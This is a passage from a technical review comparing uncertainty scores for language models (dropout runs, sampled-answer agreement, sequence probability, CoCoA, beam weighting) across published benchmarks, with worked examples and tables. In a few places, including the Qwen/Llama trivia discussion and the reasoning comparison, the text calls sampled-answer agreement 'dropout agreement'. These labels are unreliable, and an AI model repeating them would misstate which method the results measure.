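Liu and colleagues tested larger networks. They pretrained BERT-base, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also pretrained two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token as chatbots do. The dropout rates were 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

The networks without dropout predicted unseen text better. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at assigning a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout answered questions better and was slightly better at judging whether one sentence implies another.

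Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the models worse. Hillier and colleagues found that lowering the rate gradually to zero over the first 5,000 steps helped, but stopping dropout abruptly at the same point did harm. Both effects were small, so early dropout does not seem to matter much.

The largest network in these experiments is far smaller than current chatbots, and larger networks can overfit more easily. Still, the results agree with the practice of developers such as LLaMA's. Fine-tuning is different because it often repeats a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues switched dropout on for fine-tuning, so a model may have had dropout only in its last stage of training.

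### Switching dropout on afterwards

A program can remove random units from a model trained without dropout, but the usual reasons for trusting the result no longer apply. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes Monte Carlo dropout as using dropout in both training and prediction. In the Bayesian derivation, training with dropout fits the distribution over networks. The simpler argument, that training makes the masked networks agree on familiar text, also requires masks during training. If the model was trained without masks, two runs may disagree because removing units damaged the network, even if the full network would answer correctly.

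An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They tried to overwrite facts stored in BERT using two editing methods. One worked better on networks pretrained without dropout, and the other showed no difference. They attribute the better result to dropout making a network store several copies of a fact. If that is right, a dropout mask could more easily remove a known fact from a network pretrained without dropout, and a correct answer would then look unreliable. However, they did not test dropout scores.

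#### Loss of accuracy

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when dropout is on. They fine-tuned 19 models with 4 million to 355 million parameters to judge whether an answer to a question, or a continuation of a story, was right. They ran each model 100 times on 200 test items. Ten of the 19 models were less accurate with a dropout rate of 0.1 than with dropout off.

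| Model | Accuracy, dropout off | Accuracy, dropout on |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, already specialised for question answering | 0.735 | 0.497 |
| ALBERT | 0.640 | 0.489 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| ELECTRA | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| SpanBERT | 0.745 | 0.701 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT fell to the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% because half of the items were true. Runs this inaccurate are probably weak evidence of what the full network has learned.

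Caiado and Hahsler also report that high dropout lowered accuracy by 27 points on factual questions but only 1 point on story continuations. They conclude that memory depends on stable representations, which dropout disrupts. A simpler explanation is that accuracy on the stories could not fall much, because most models were already close to guessing. Even at the ordinary dropout rate, four of the five best models scored between 0.46 and 0.54 on them.

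These models were small and chose between two labels, and the study did not test whether disagreement between runs predicted wrong answers. Disagreement could still predict them when the runs are less accurate than the full network, because the user would keep the full network's answer. The results do show that a dropout rate as low as 0.1 can severely disrupt a model. The 19 models included BERT and GPT-2 models, which were pretrained with dropout, so the problem is not limited to networks pretrained without it.

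#### Whether the disagreement is informative

In *Distilling What Matters*, a paper on distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) consider the concern that dropout might reveal nothing in models trained without it. They applied a dropout rate of 0.1 to two larger models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, and ran each three times on 500 texts. Epistemic uncertainty, calculated from entropies as in the Canberra example, was above zero for every text. The probability of the top token changed by 0.07 to 0.08 on average.

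This is a weak test because almost any random change to a network makes its predictions differ slightly, which gives a value above zero. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, so it does not represent the models in question. The distillation results are better evidence. Sengupta and colleagues report that the small model learned more when training skipped batches on which the larger model's runs disagreed but the small model's runs agreed, so the disagreement seems to contain some information about when the larger model is a bad teacher.

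In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) switched dropout on in Gemma-2B-it and other models and estimated the uncertainty at each token of existing texts. The epistemic part correlated more with the model's loss on the actual next token, and the aleatoric part correlated more with the entropy of the prediction. The dropout runs thus tended to disagree where the model predicted badly, as we would hope. But the researchers wanted to know which tokens to train on, and they did not check whether disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

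None of these experiments settles whether dropout scores work on a large language model pretrained without dropout. A convincing test would label such a model's own answers as right or wrong, then compare how well dropout, sentence probability and token sampling predict those labels.

### From dropout runs to token samples

Most researchers still compare several outputs, but they keep the weights fixed and get the randomness from sampling tokens instead. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for large language models, classifies dropout and token sampling very differently.

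| | Monte Carlo dropout | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the variation | Model parameters | Decoding |
| Access needed | Internals of the model | Text of the answers |
| Training needed | Full training | None |
| Computation | High | Low |

Benchmarks such as LM-Polygraph, from Vashurin and colleagues, include a score called "lexical similarity", which they credit to Fomicheva and colleagues. It has the same formula as Fomicheva and colleagues' D-Lex-Sim, but the benchmarks compute it on outputs generated by sampling tokens rather than by using dropout. A benchmark result for lexical similarity therefore doesn't test dropout agreement.

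Later scores still used sampled tokens but compared the answers' meanings instead of their word overlap. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" would go together, and then calculates the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten sampled answers give Canberra as the capital of Australia and three give Sydney, the entropy calculated from these counts is 0.88 bits. If all ten give Canberra, the entropy is 0, however much the wording varies. The usual version weights the groups by the probabilities of the answers in them, so it needs token probabilities as well as text.

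SelfCheckGPT, also from 2023, checks how consistent each of several samples is with the answer the user will read. MC-DSim makes a similar comparison between the original translation and dropout runs. Lin and colleagues (2024) treat the samples as points in a network, linked according to how similar they are. One of their scores, Deg, is essentially one minus the average similarity between samples. It is therefore close to D-Lex-Sim with the sign reversed, but it uses a better measure of similarity and gets its randomness from sampling tokens instead of dropout.

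The clearest reason to sample tokens instead of using dropout is limited access to the model's parameters. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the Bayesian calculation needs a distribution over parameters, but the parameters of large language models are very numerous and often inaccessible.

Computation is a good reason to avoid training several large models, but not to prefer token sampling over decoding with dropout, because ten sampled answers take about as many steps as ten dropout answers of the same length. Rescoring one existing answer under ten dropout masks would take less computation than either.

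### What the two kinds of agreement measure

The table compares two invented situations for a question with two possible answers, X and Y, each one token long. In the first, every masked network is equally unsure. In the second, each masked network is almost certain, but half choose X and half choose Y.

| | Every mask is unsure | The masks contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | X 0.6, Y 0.4 | X 0.99, Y 0.01 |
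| Masked networks | All: X 0.6, Y 0.4 | Half: X 0.99, half: Y 0.99 |
| Agreement between two token samples | 52% | 98% |
| Agreement between two dropout runs, greedy decoding | 100% | 50% |
| Agreement between two dropout runs, token sampling | 52% | 50% |
| Log-probability of X, full network | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| Log-probability of X, averaged over masks | −0.51 | −2.31 |

Two token samples agree if both are X or both are Y. When every mask gives X a probability of 0.6 and Y a probability of 0.4, this happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Greedy decoding hides this uncertainty, as beam search did in the earlier Sydney example, because it picks X under every mask, so the dropout runs agree perfectly. When different masks produce different answers, the full network almost always produces X, so token samples agree 98% of the time, and only the dropout runs show that the answer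 depends on which units are present.

The unsure masks have 0.97 bits of entropy, all of it aleatoric. The contradictory masks have 1 bit in total, of which 0.92 is epistemic. Sampling tokens from fixed weights cannot isolate the epistemic part, because that requires more than one network.

The dropout-averaged probability falls in both situations, and further when the masks contradict each other. Combining dropout with token sampling also reveals both problems, but the agreement rates of 52% and 50% are too close to show which problem is present.

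The contradictory masks are an extreme case. A full network often behaves roughly like an average of its masked versions, so it would rarely give X a probability of 0.99 if half of them gave Y a high probability. Such a contradiction would also be hard to interpret in a model pretrained without dropout. It might reflect uncertainty about X, or the full model might be reliable on X but work badly with units missing.

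#### Agreement from the same distribution as probability

Replacing dropout with token sampling also changes the comparison between probability and agreement. In the translation studies, sentence probability came from one network and dropout agreement from many, whereas in most studies of large language models, both scores come from the same network with the same weights.

For a one-token answer, sampled agreement adds no information beyond the token probabilities. The 52% in the example is the sum of the squared probabilities, so anyone who can see the distribution can calculate it without sampling. Sampling does add information for longer answers, because samples with different wordings can be counted as the same answer. In the earlier example of a correct answer with three wordings at 0.3 each, two samples would agree in meaning at least 81% of the time.

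Sampled agreement also depends on temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the answer with probability 0.6 rises to 0.69, and agreement between samples rises from 52% to 57%. Near a temperature of zero, the samples almost always agree, even if the model gives other answers substantial probability at a temperature of 1. The dropout rate has a similar effect on dropout agreement, so agreement figures from either method are hard to interpret without the settings used.

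### Other ways of varying the weights

Some researchers still vary the weights of large language models, but without dropout. Many of their methods build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A with a rank of 8 have 65,536 in total, which makes it practical to train and store several versions of B and A.

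A **LoRA ensemble** consists of several of these small additions, called adapters, trained for the same base model. Ou and colleagues describe this as a way to get an ensemble through ordinary fine-tuning.

**Bayesian LoRA** uses one adapter but replaces some of its fixed entries with probability distributions. BLoB gives each entry of the adapter's matrix A a normal distribution and learns its mean and spread during fine-tuning. TFB needs no further training and searches for the largest suitable spread. With either method, a program can then draw as many versions of the adapter as it needs.

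Both approaches leave the base model unchanged, so the variants share whatever it learned in pretraining, including falsehoods. They may disagree about what they learned in fine-tuning but all repeat a mistake from pretraining. According to *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), researchers have mainly tested Bayesian versions of large language models on single- and multiple-choice questions, checking whether confidence matches accuracy. These tests provide little evidence about how well the methods rank free text.

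#### Random noise without training

TokUR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs neither an adapter nor fine-tuning. For each weight matrix it perturbs in the attention layers, it finds the few directions in which the matrix has the strongest effect and adds random noise along them. If W₀ is the original matrix, the perturbed one is

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

where U′ contains those directions and the entries of ε are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The user chooses the spread of that distribution.

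The model generates its answer with the original weights. TokUR then uses several perturbed versions of those weights to calculate total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at each token, and adds up each kind over the whole answer. Like the dropout-averaged probability, it scores one fixed answer without comparing different texts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on solutions to math problems. The epistemic part identified incorrect solutions better than the baselines did on three benchmarks. The scores also helped choose the best of several solutions and guide the model as it wrote. This is some of the most direct evidence that varying the weights is useful for free text from large language models.

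There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation, though. Adding up uncertainty over tokens gives longer solutions higher scores, so if models tend to write longer solutions to problems they get wrong, length alone could account for part of the success. The noise also has no more basis in training than dropout does in a model pretrained without it, because its spread isn't fitted to what the model has or hasn't learned. The case for TokUR therefore depends on its results, not on the Bayesian formula.

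TokUR also assumes new noise in the weights at every token, which amounts to averaging the networks' probabilities for each token and then multiplying the averages. Zhang and colleagues argue that using one set of weights for the whole answer is incompatible with generating text token by token. This claim seems too strong, because Malinin and Gales used each network's probability for the whole output, and a program can likewise rescore a finished answer with one set of weights at a time.

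### Dropout in a separate detector

Some recent papers report that Monte Carlo dropout improves hallucination detection, but they use it in a different network from the one that wrote the text. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 to estimate the probability that a response is a hallucination, given the question and a source of knowledge. They trained and tested it on HaluEval, a set of 30,000 responses, half of them hallucinations that ChatGPT was asked to write. On the 4,500 test responses, they compared one pass through the detector without dropout with the average of 20 passes with dropout.

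| | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, dropout off | 91.3% | 0.977 |
| Average of 20 passes, dropout on | 93.2% | 0.978 |

Dropout here varies the detector's output and gives no information about whether the model that wrote the response was uncertain. Low disagreement is a sign that the detector's classification is reliable, not that the response is, because every pass may classify the response as a hallucination.

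Accuracy improved, but AUROC, which measures ranking, barely changed. Suppose a detector gives every hallucination a probability of at least 0.4 and every faithful response at most 0.3. Its ranking is perfect, but a cutoff of 0.5 would miss any hallucination scored below 0.5. Raising all the probabilities a little would improve accuracy without changing the order. Something similar may have happened here, so choosing a better cutoff for the single pass might have gained much of the same accuracy with a twentieth of the computation.

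The detector transferred badly to SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, where its AUROC was 0.515 and it labelled nearly all the claims as hallucinations. Dropout helped translation systems most on unfamiliar text, so SciFact would have been a good test of whether the detector's passes disagreed more on unfamiliar claims. Chundru and Biswas did not report that comparison.

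## Benchmarks on question answering, summarisation and other tasks

Most large language models don't use dropout, so recent large studies have compared probability with agreement between sampled answers. They cover trivia questions, school mathematics, summaries and computer code as well as translation. No score is best in every setting, and some rankings reverse when researchers change how they measure output quality.

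### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues computed nearly 30 scores on the same outputs from two models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. For the main tests they used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

| Dataset | Task | Average length of the reference, in tokens | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 3 | Accuracy |
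| CoQA | Questions about a passage, asked as a conversation | 4 | AlignScore |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions without a source text | 4 | AlignScore |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems with working | 129 | Accuracy |
| XSum | Very short summaries of news articles | 30 | ROUGE-L and AlignScore |
| WMT14 and WMT19 | French and German into English | 33 | COMET and AlignScore |

AlignScore is a neural network that scores how well one text supports another. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The results are prediction rejection ratios (PRR). In the task-by-task results, the calculation stops once half of the outputs have been rejected, since few users would discard more.

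### Agreement in words and in meaning

The benchmark's version of lexical agreement compares sampled answers with ROUGE-L. Two other scores, semantic entropy and the degree-matrix score (Deg), compare meanings with a language-inference model. For K sampled answers with similarities s_ij between 0 and 1, the degree-matrix score is

1 − (sum of all s_ij) / K²

where the sum includes each answer's similarity of 1 to itself. A high value means disagreement. The table applies the formula to two invented sets of answers, first with simple word overlap and then with a similarity of 0.95 for answers that mean the same and 0.02 for answers that do not.

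| Three sampled answers | Disagreement by words | Disagreement by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "It is Canberra" | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "The capital is Sydney" | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Comparing meanings separates the two sets clearly, but word overlap barely does, because "The capital is Sydney" shares more words with one of the correct answers than "Canberra" does.

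Semantic entropy, calculated from counts, would be 0 bits for the first set and 0.92 bits for the second. Calculating it requires deciding whether two answers belong in the same group, which is easy for city names and hard for two summaries that share half their content. The degree-matrix score can use a similarity of 0.5 for such a pair. A related score, EigV, estimates the number of groups and can take fractional values.

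The degree-matrix score's performance also depends on which probability it takes from the inference model. One version uses the probability that one answer implies the other, and another uses 1 minus the probability that they contradict each other. On the longest outputs in the benchmark, the first had a PRR of 0.63 and the second 0.20. Two long texts about different things rarely contradict each other, so a lack of contradiction is weak evidence of agreement.

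### Why length seems to decide the winner

Vashurin and colleagues grouped both models' outputs by length in characters, with about the same number of outputs in each group. The table gives the PRR, with AlignScore as the measure of quality.

| Length | Raw sequence probability | Sentence probability | Lexical agreement | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
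| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Probability performs better on outputs of up to six characters, and agreement performs better from about 25. There are good reasons to expect this crossover. When the answer is a single token, the token probabilities give exactly what a handful of samples can only roughly estimate. A long output can be worded in many ways, and sampling shows whether the content changes along with the wording. Raw sequence probability penalises length, but this cannot be the main cause, because sentence probability corrects for length and its performance declines just as much on longer outputs.

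However, the size of the gap on long outputs is probably misleading. Each length group mixes outputs from tasks that differ greatly in measured quality. The average AlignScore was 0.03 to 0.07 for summaries and 0.81 to 0.85 for translations. A score can therefore do well on a mixed group by rating summaries as less certain than translations, even if it does not separate good summaries from bad ones. Something like this must have happened, because the degree-matrix score reached 0.77 and 0.78 on outputs of 86 to 210 characters, while no score exceeded 0.31 by AlignScore on any single translation or summarisation dataset.

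### Results within each task

Results for single tasks avoid this problem. The table averages the PRR over the two models and, for translation, over the two datasets.

| Task and measure of quality | Raw sequence probability | Sentence probability | Lexical agreement | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| CoQA, AlignScore | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
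| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| XSum, AlignScore | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Translation, COMET | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Translation, AlignScore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Probability has its clearest advantage on **multiple-choice questions**. The answer is a letter, so the wording can't vary, and comparing "B" with "C" using a language-inference model reveals little. If an interface returns only text, asking the model for its confidence seems to work better than sampling. GPT-4o-mini's stated numerical confidence had a PRR of 0.37 to 0.44 on MMLU, while agreement scores had 0.29 to 0.32. On CoQA and TriviaQA, agreement did better than stated confidence.

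On short free answers, agreement leads by a few hundredths, much less than the results for the mixed-length groups suggest. Lexical agreement has a similarly small lead on mathematics, even though these outputs are the longest in the benchmark. The degree-matrix score does badly on mathematics, perhaps because an inference model has difficulty detecting that two long, similar solutions end in different numbers.

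In **translation**, the ranking depends on how quality is measured. Both probability scores beat the degree-matrix score under COMET, but the degree-matrix score beats everything else in the table under AlignScore. AlignScore measures whether one text supports another, as does the inference model inside the degree-matrix score. The two may make the same errors, which would make the degree-matrix score look better than it is. COMET was built for translation, so it seems the safer measure here.

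The benchmark again shows that recognising unfamiliar input is not the same as finding errors. The Mahalanobis distance from the training data had a PRR between −0.14 and −0.02 on the three datasets with short answers, although it reached 0.29 and 0.38 on mathematics.

#### Summaries and the choice of reference

On XSum, the PRR of probability scores is near zero or negative. Vashurin and colleagues judged each summary by comparing it with the dataset's single reference summary, although an article has many good summaries. The average AlignScore was only 0.03 to 0.07, so almost every summary was rated as bad. Even a score that tracks faithfulness to the article would get a low PRR under this measure.

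*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) used AlignScore to compare each summary with the article instead. The average AlignScore rose to about 0.8, and the ranking of the scores reversed.

| Mistral 7B on XSum, PRR | Compared with the reference summary | Compared with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Degree matrix | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The two studies may also have used different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to produce a reversal. Probability is probably a better signal when summaries are judged against the article because a summary that stays close to the article's wording tends to be both probable and faithful. That comparison is the relevant one for detecting invented claims, so probability is informative for that purpose.

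#### Single claims

A single score for a whole biography does not show which of its claims are false. Comparing several sampled biographies is also difficult because they may not mention the same facts. Vashurin and colleagues had several models write biographies of 100 people, split the texts into claims and asked GPT-4 whether each claim was supported. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones on 98% of the 97 English claims checked and on 89% of those checked in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

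For 2,499 English claims by a Mistral model, the raw sequence probability of the claim's words had an AUROC of 0.65, and sentence probability had 0.62. Claim-conditioned probability, which leaves out alternatives that neither match nor contradict the claim, reached 0.74. For Chinese claims, the first two scores were at chance (0.51 and 0.50), and claim-conditioned probability reached 0.61. Removing irrelevant alternatives therefore helps, but none of these scores is good enough to replace checking the facts.

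### The 2026 comparison

In 2026, Ou and colleagues tested 21 scores on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automated tests. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. They also ran the much larger DeepSeek-V3 through an API, but only with scores that need no access to the model's internals. In the first round, the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

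The degree-matrix score and EigV came first in an overall ranking, followed by raw sequence probability. This ranking averages seven measures, three of which test calibration, so it depends partly on whether the values are on the right scale. The average AUROC over the four smaller models and three tasks is 0.63 for the degree-matrix score, 0.59 for raw sequence probability and 0.58 for sentence probability. The degree-matrix score still leads on this measure, but the results differ greatly between the two families of models.

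| Task and model | Raw sequence probability | Sentence probability | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HumanEval, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
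| HumanEval, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

On trivia questions, dropout agreement performs much better than sentence probability with the Llama models. Sentence probability performs better with the larger Qwen model and about as well as agreement with the smaller one. Ou and colleagues do not explain why the results differ between models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a ranking found on one model will hold for another, even on the same questions.

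Results on code are similarly split, with sentence probability doing better than agreement for both Qwen models and worse for both Llama models. With only 164 problems, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so the Qwen result could easily be chance. The gap of 0.17 for the larger Llama model is less likely to be. For DeepSeek-V3, the degree-matrix score had an AUROC of 0.41, no better than guessing.

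Agreement would be unreliable for code because correct programs can look completely different, and a single symbol can make one of two nearly identical programs fail. A model trained to judge whether English sentences imply each other is poorly equipped for either case. Running the sampled programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would be a more sensible test of agreement.

P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, gave the most uneven results. On TriviaQA, it was the best of all the scores with Qwen3-4B, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its AUROC was only 0.52 and 0.49 with the two Llama models. It had also been close to useless on average for the older models in LM-Polygraph.

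### Answers that follow written reasoning

In a second round, Ou and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, as many current models do by default. The table compares the AUROC with and without reasoning.

| Task and model | Sentence probability, without → with | Degree matrix, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.84 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.82 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.88 |
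| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.39 → 0.64 | 0.46 → 0.88 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.87 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.67 |

With reasoning, dropout agreement beats sentence probability in every row, by a wide margin for the Qwen models. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, the order of the two scores reversed.

The probability of an answer says little once the reasoning is on the page. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of two ways. It takes the first 70% of the time, which leads to 42, and the second 30% of the time, which leads to 36. By the time it states its answer, the result is already in the text above, so it gives that result a probability of 0.99 whichever way it went. The chance of an answer over all possible lines of reasoning is

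p(answer) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(answer | reasoning)

which is about 0.7 for 42 and 0.3 for 36. The final tokens reveal only the last factor, and that factor is 0.99 in both cases. Sampling whole solutions does reveal the uncertainty, because two samples would agree only 58% of the time.

If the whole text is scored, and the reasoning takes 200 tokens while the answer takes three, sentence probability mostly measures how predictable the wording of the reasoning is.

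Ou and colleagues attribute the gain in agreement to the richer information in the reasoning, which lets a score compare steps as well as answers. The example suggests a simpler explanation, that reasoning moves the model's uncertainty from the final tokens to the choice of reasoning path, where only repeated runs can detect it. Scores designed for reasoning did not do better. Four variants of CoT-UQ, which gives more weight to important steps, had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.57 on TriviaQA and GSM8K with the Qwen models.

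The improvement on GSM8K needs some caution. Without reasoning, the models got more than nine in ten of the problems wrong, and with so few correct answers the AUROC is very noisy. With reasoning, the Qwen models solved most of the problems. The difference between the two rounds therefore reflects both a change in how well the scores work and a large change in the answers being ranked. Comparing scores within the second round avoids this problem and gives the most convincing evidence for agreement in any of these benchmarks. On code, reasoning made the scores slightly worse on average.

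### Multiplying probability by disagreement

If probability and agreement fail on different outputs, a combination should beat both. Semantic entropy is already a combination in its usual form, and so is SAR, which extends the meaning-based weights of TokenSAR from single tokens to several sampled answers. In the CoCoA paper, Vashurin and colleagues argue that such methods average over all the samples, although the user will read only one output. Their own method starts from that output, y, and multiplies two numbers:

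CoCoA = u(y) × (1/M) Σ (1 − s(y, yᵢ))

Here u(y) is an uncertainty based on probability, such as the negative log of the raw sequence probability, and the second factor is the average difference between y and M sampled outputs.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a correct answer with three equally probable wordings and a wrong answer with only one. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise.

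| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wording | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Negative log-probability | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Average difference from the samples | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| CoCoA | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Unlike probability alone, the product correctly makes the wrong answer the more suspect of the two.

Multiplying also worked better than adding in their tests. This is unsurprising, because the negative log-probability of a long output may be 50, while the average difference cannot exceed 1 and so would hardly affect a sum. In a product, rescaling the first factor does not change the ranking. However, if every sample repeats the same wrong answer, the average difference is zero, which makes the product zero, and CoCoA rates the answer as perfectly reliable, however improbable the wording.

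The table gives the PRR for answers produced by greedy decoding, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B.

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CoCoA with raw sequence probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Sentence probability | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| CoCoA with sentence probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
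| Degree matrix | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The gains over plain probability are modest for questions and summaries and large for translation. The combination beat the plain score in 53 of 54 comparisons across three models, three kinds of task, three probability-based scores and two ways of choosing the output. The lead over the degree-matrix score is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the different network CoCoA used to measure similarity, which was trained to rate how similar two sentences are. On CoQA and TriviaQA, though, CoCoA would have done better with an inference model.

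### Beam search in place of random samples

All the agreement scores so far use random sampling, which wastes samples on duplicates when answers are short. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from a small Gemma model. When the answers were short, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one.

They replaced the random samples with the outputs that beam search keeps, which are all different. Since beam search returns an answer once whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.01, they weight each output by its share of the total probability:

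wᵢ = p(bᵢ) / Σ p(bⱼ)

The disagreement is then the weighted average difference between the user's answer and the beam outputs. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to Canberra, 0.25 to Sydney and 0.05 to Melbourne, and the user's answer is Canberra. The true average difference is 0.30, and a beam of three gives exactly that. Ten random samples also give 0.30 on average, but with a typical error of 0.14, so the same question might score 0.2 in one run and 0.4 in the next. Without the weights, the three beam outputs would give 0.67, because Melbourne would count as much as Canberra.

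Fadeeva and colleagues also state that beam search is guaranteed a smaller expected squared error than random sampling whenever its M outputs hold more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability, which is 84% for ten outputs. About 23% of the TriviaQA questions met this condition. But the proof uses the largest possible error of random sampling, and a guarantee would need the smallest. Suppose ten beam outputs hold 85% of the probability and all mean the same as the answer, while the remaining 15% means something else. The true disagreement is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, for a squared error of 0.0225. Ten random samples have a lower expected squared error of 0.15 × 0.85 / 10, or about 0.013. The guarantee holds for every distribution if the beam outputs have more than M/(M + 1) of the probability, or 91% for ten outputs, and fewer questions will meet that condition.

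This mistake does not undermine the method, since beam search can outperform random sampling well below either threshold if the outputs it misses resemble the ones it finds. Fadeeva and colleagues report consistent improvements over random sampling on six question-answering datasets. The approach suits short answers. For a long text, ten beam outputs cover a tiny part of the total probability and often differ only in a word or two, so they would tend to agree whether or not the content is right. The method also needs token probabilities, so it loses the main practical advantage of agreement scores, which is that they work without them.

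### Problems with the evaluations

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they decide what counts as a good output.

#### Word overlap as a measure of quality

Many studies label an answer by its word overlap with a reference. Vashurin and colleagues object that ROUGE-L gives a high score to an answer that differs from the reference only by "not", although it means the opposite. The choice of metric also strongly affected their own results for conditional PMI, a score that penalises words that would have been probable even without the article. On summaries by Stable LM, its PRR was 0.61 by ROUGE-L, far ahead of every other score, but 0.04 by AlignScore.

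#### Length in both the score and the label

Length can create a false link between a score and a label. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and two answers are both correct.

| Answer | ROUGE-L with the reference | Label with a cutoff of 0.3 | Raw sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1.00 | Correct | Higher |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.29 | Wrong | Lower |

The longer answer scores lower on overlap because five of its six words are not in the reference. It also has the lower raw sequence probability, so that measure's score for detecting errors rises even though the answer contains no error. Sentence probability's score would rise less, and might even fall, because padding can raise the probability it assigns to the longer answer.

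For question answering, LM-Polygraph checks whether the model's answer supports the reference, so extra words do not count against a correct answer. This may favour long answers, since an answer that mentions several candidates has more chances to include the right one. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on the final number of a mathematics problem is largely free of bias for or against long answers, which is a reason to give those results more weight.

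#### Arbitrary cutoffs and missing baselines

AUROC depends on the cutoff between good and bad outputs, as the worked example with five translations showed, so figures from papers that use different cutoffs are not comparable.

Vashurin and colleagues also found that many papers compare a new method only with entropy and leave out raw sequence probability, which can make a weak method look strong. On MMLU with Stable LM, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.22. This would look like a large improvement over mean token entropy, which had 0.08, but it is less than half the score of raw sequence probability, which had 0.52.

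#### Scores tested on different answers

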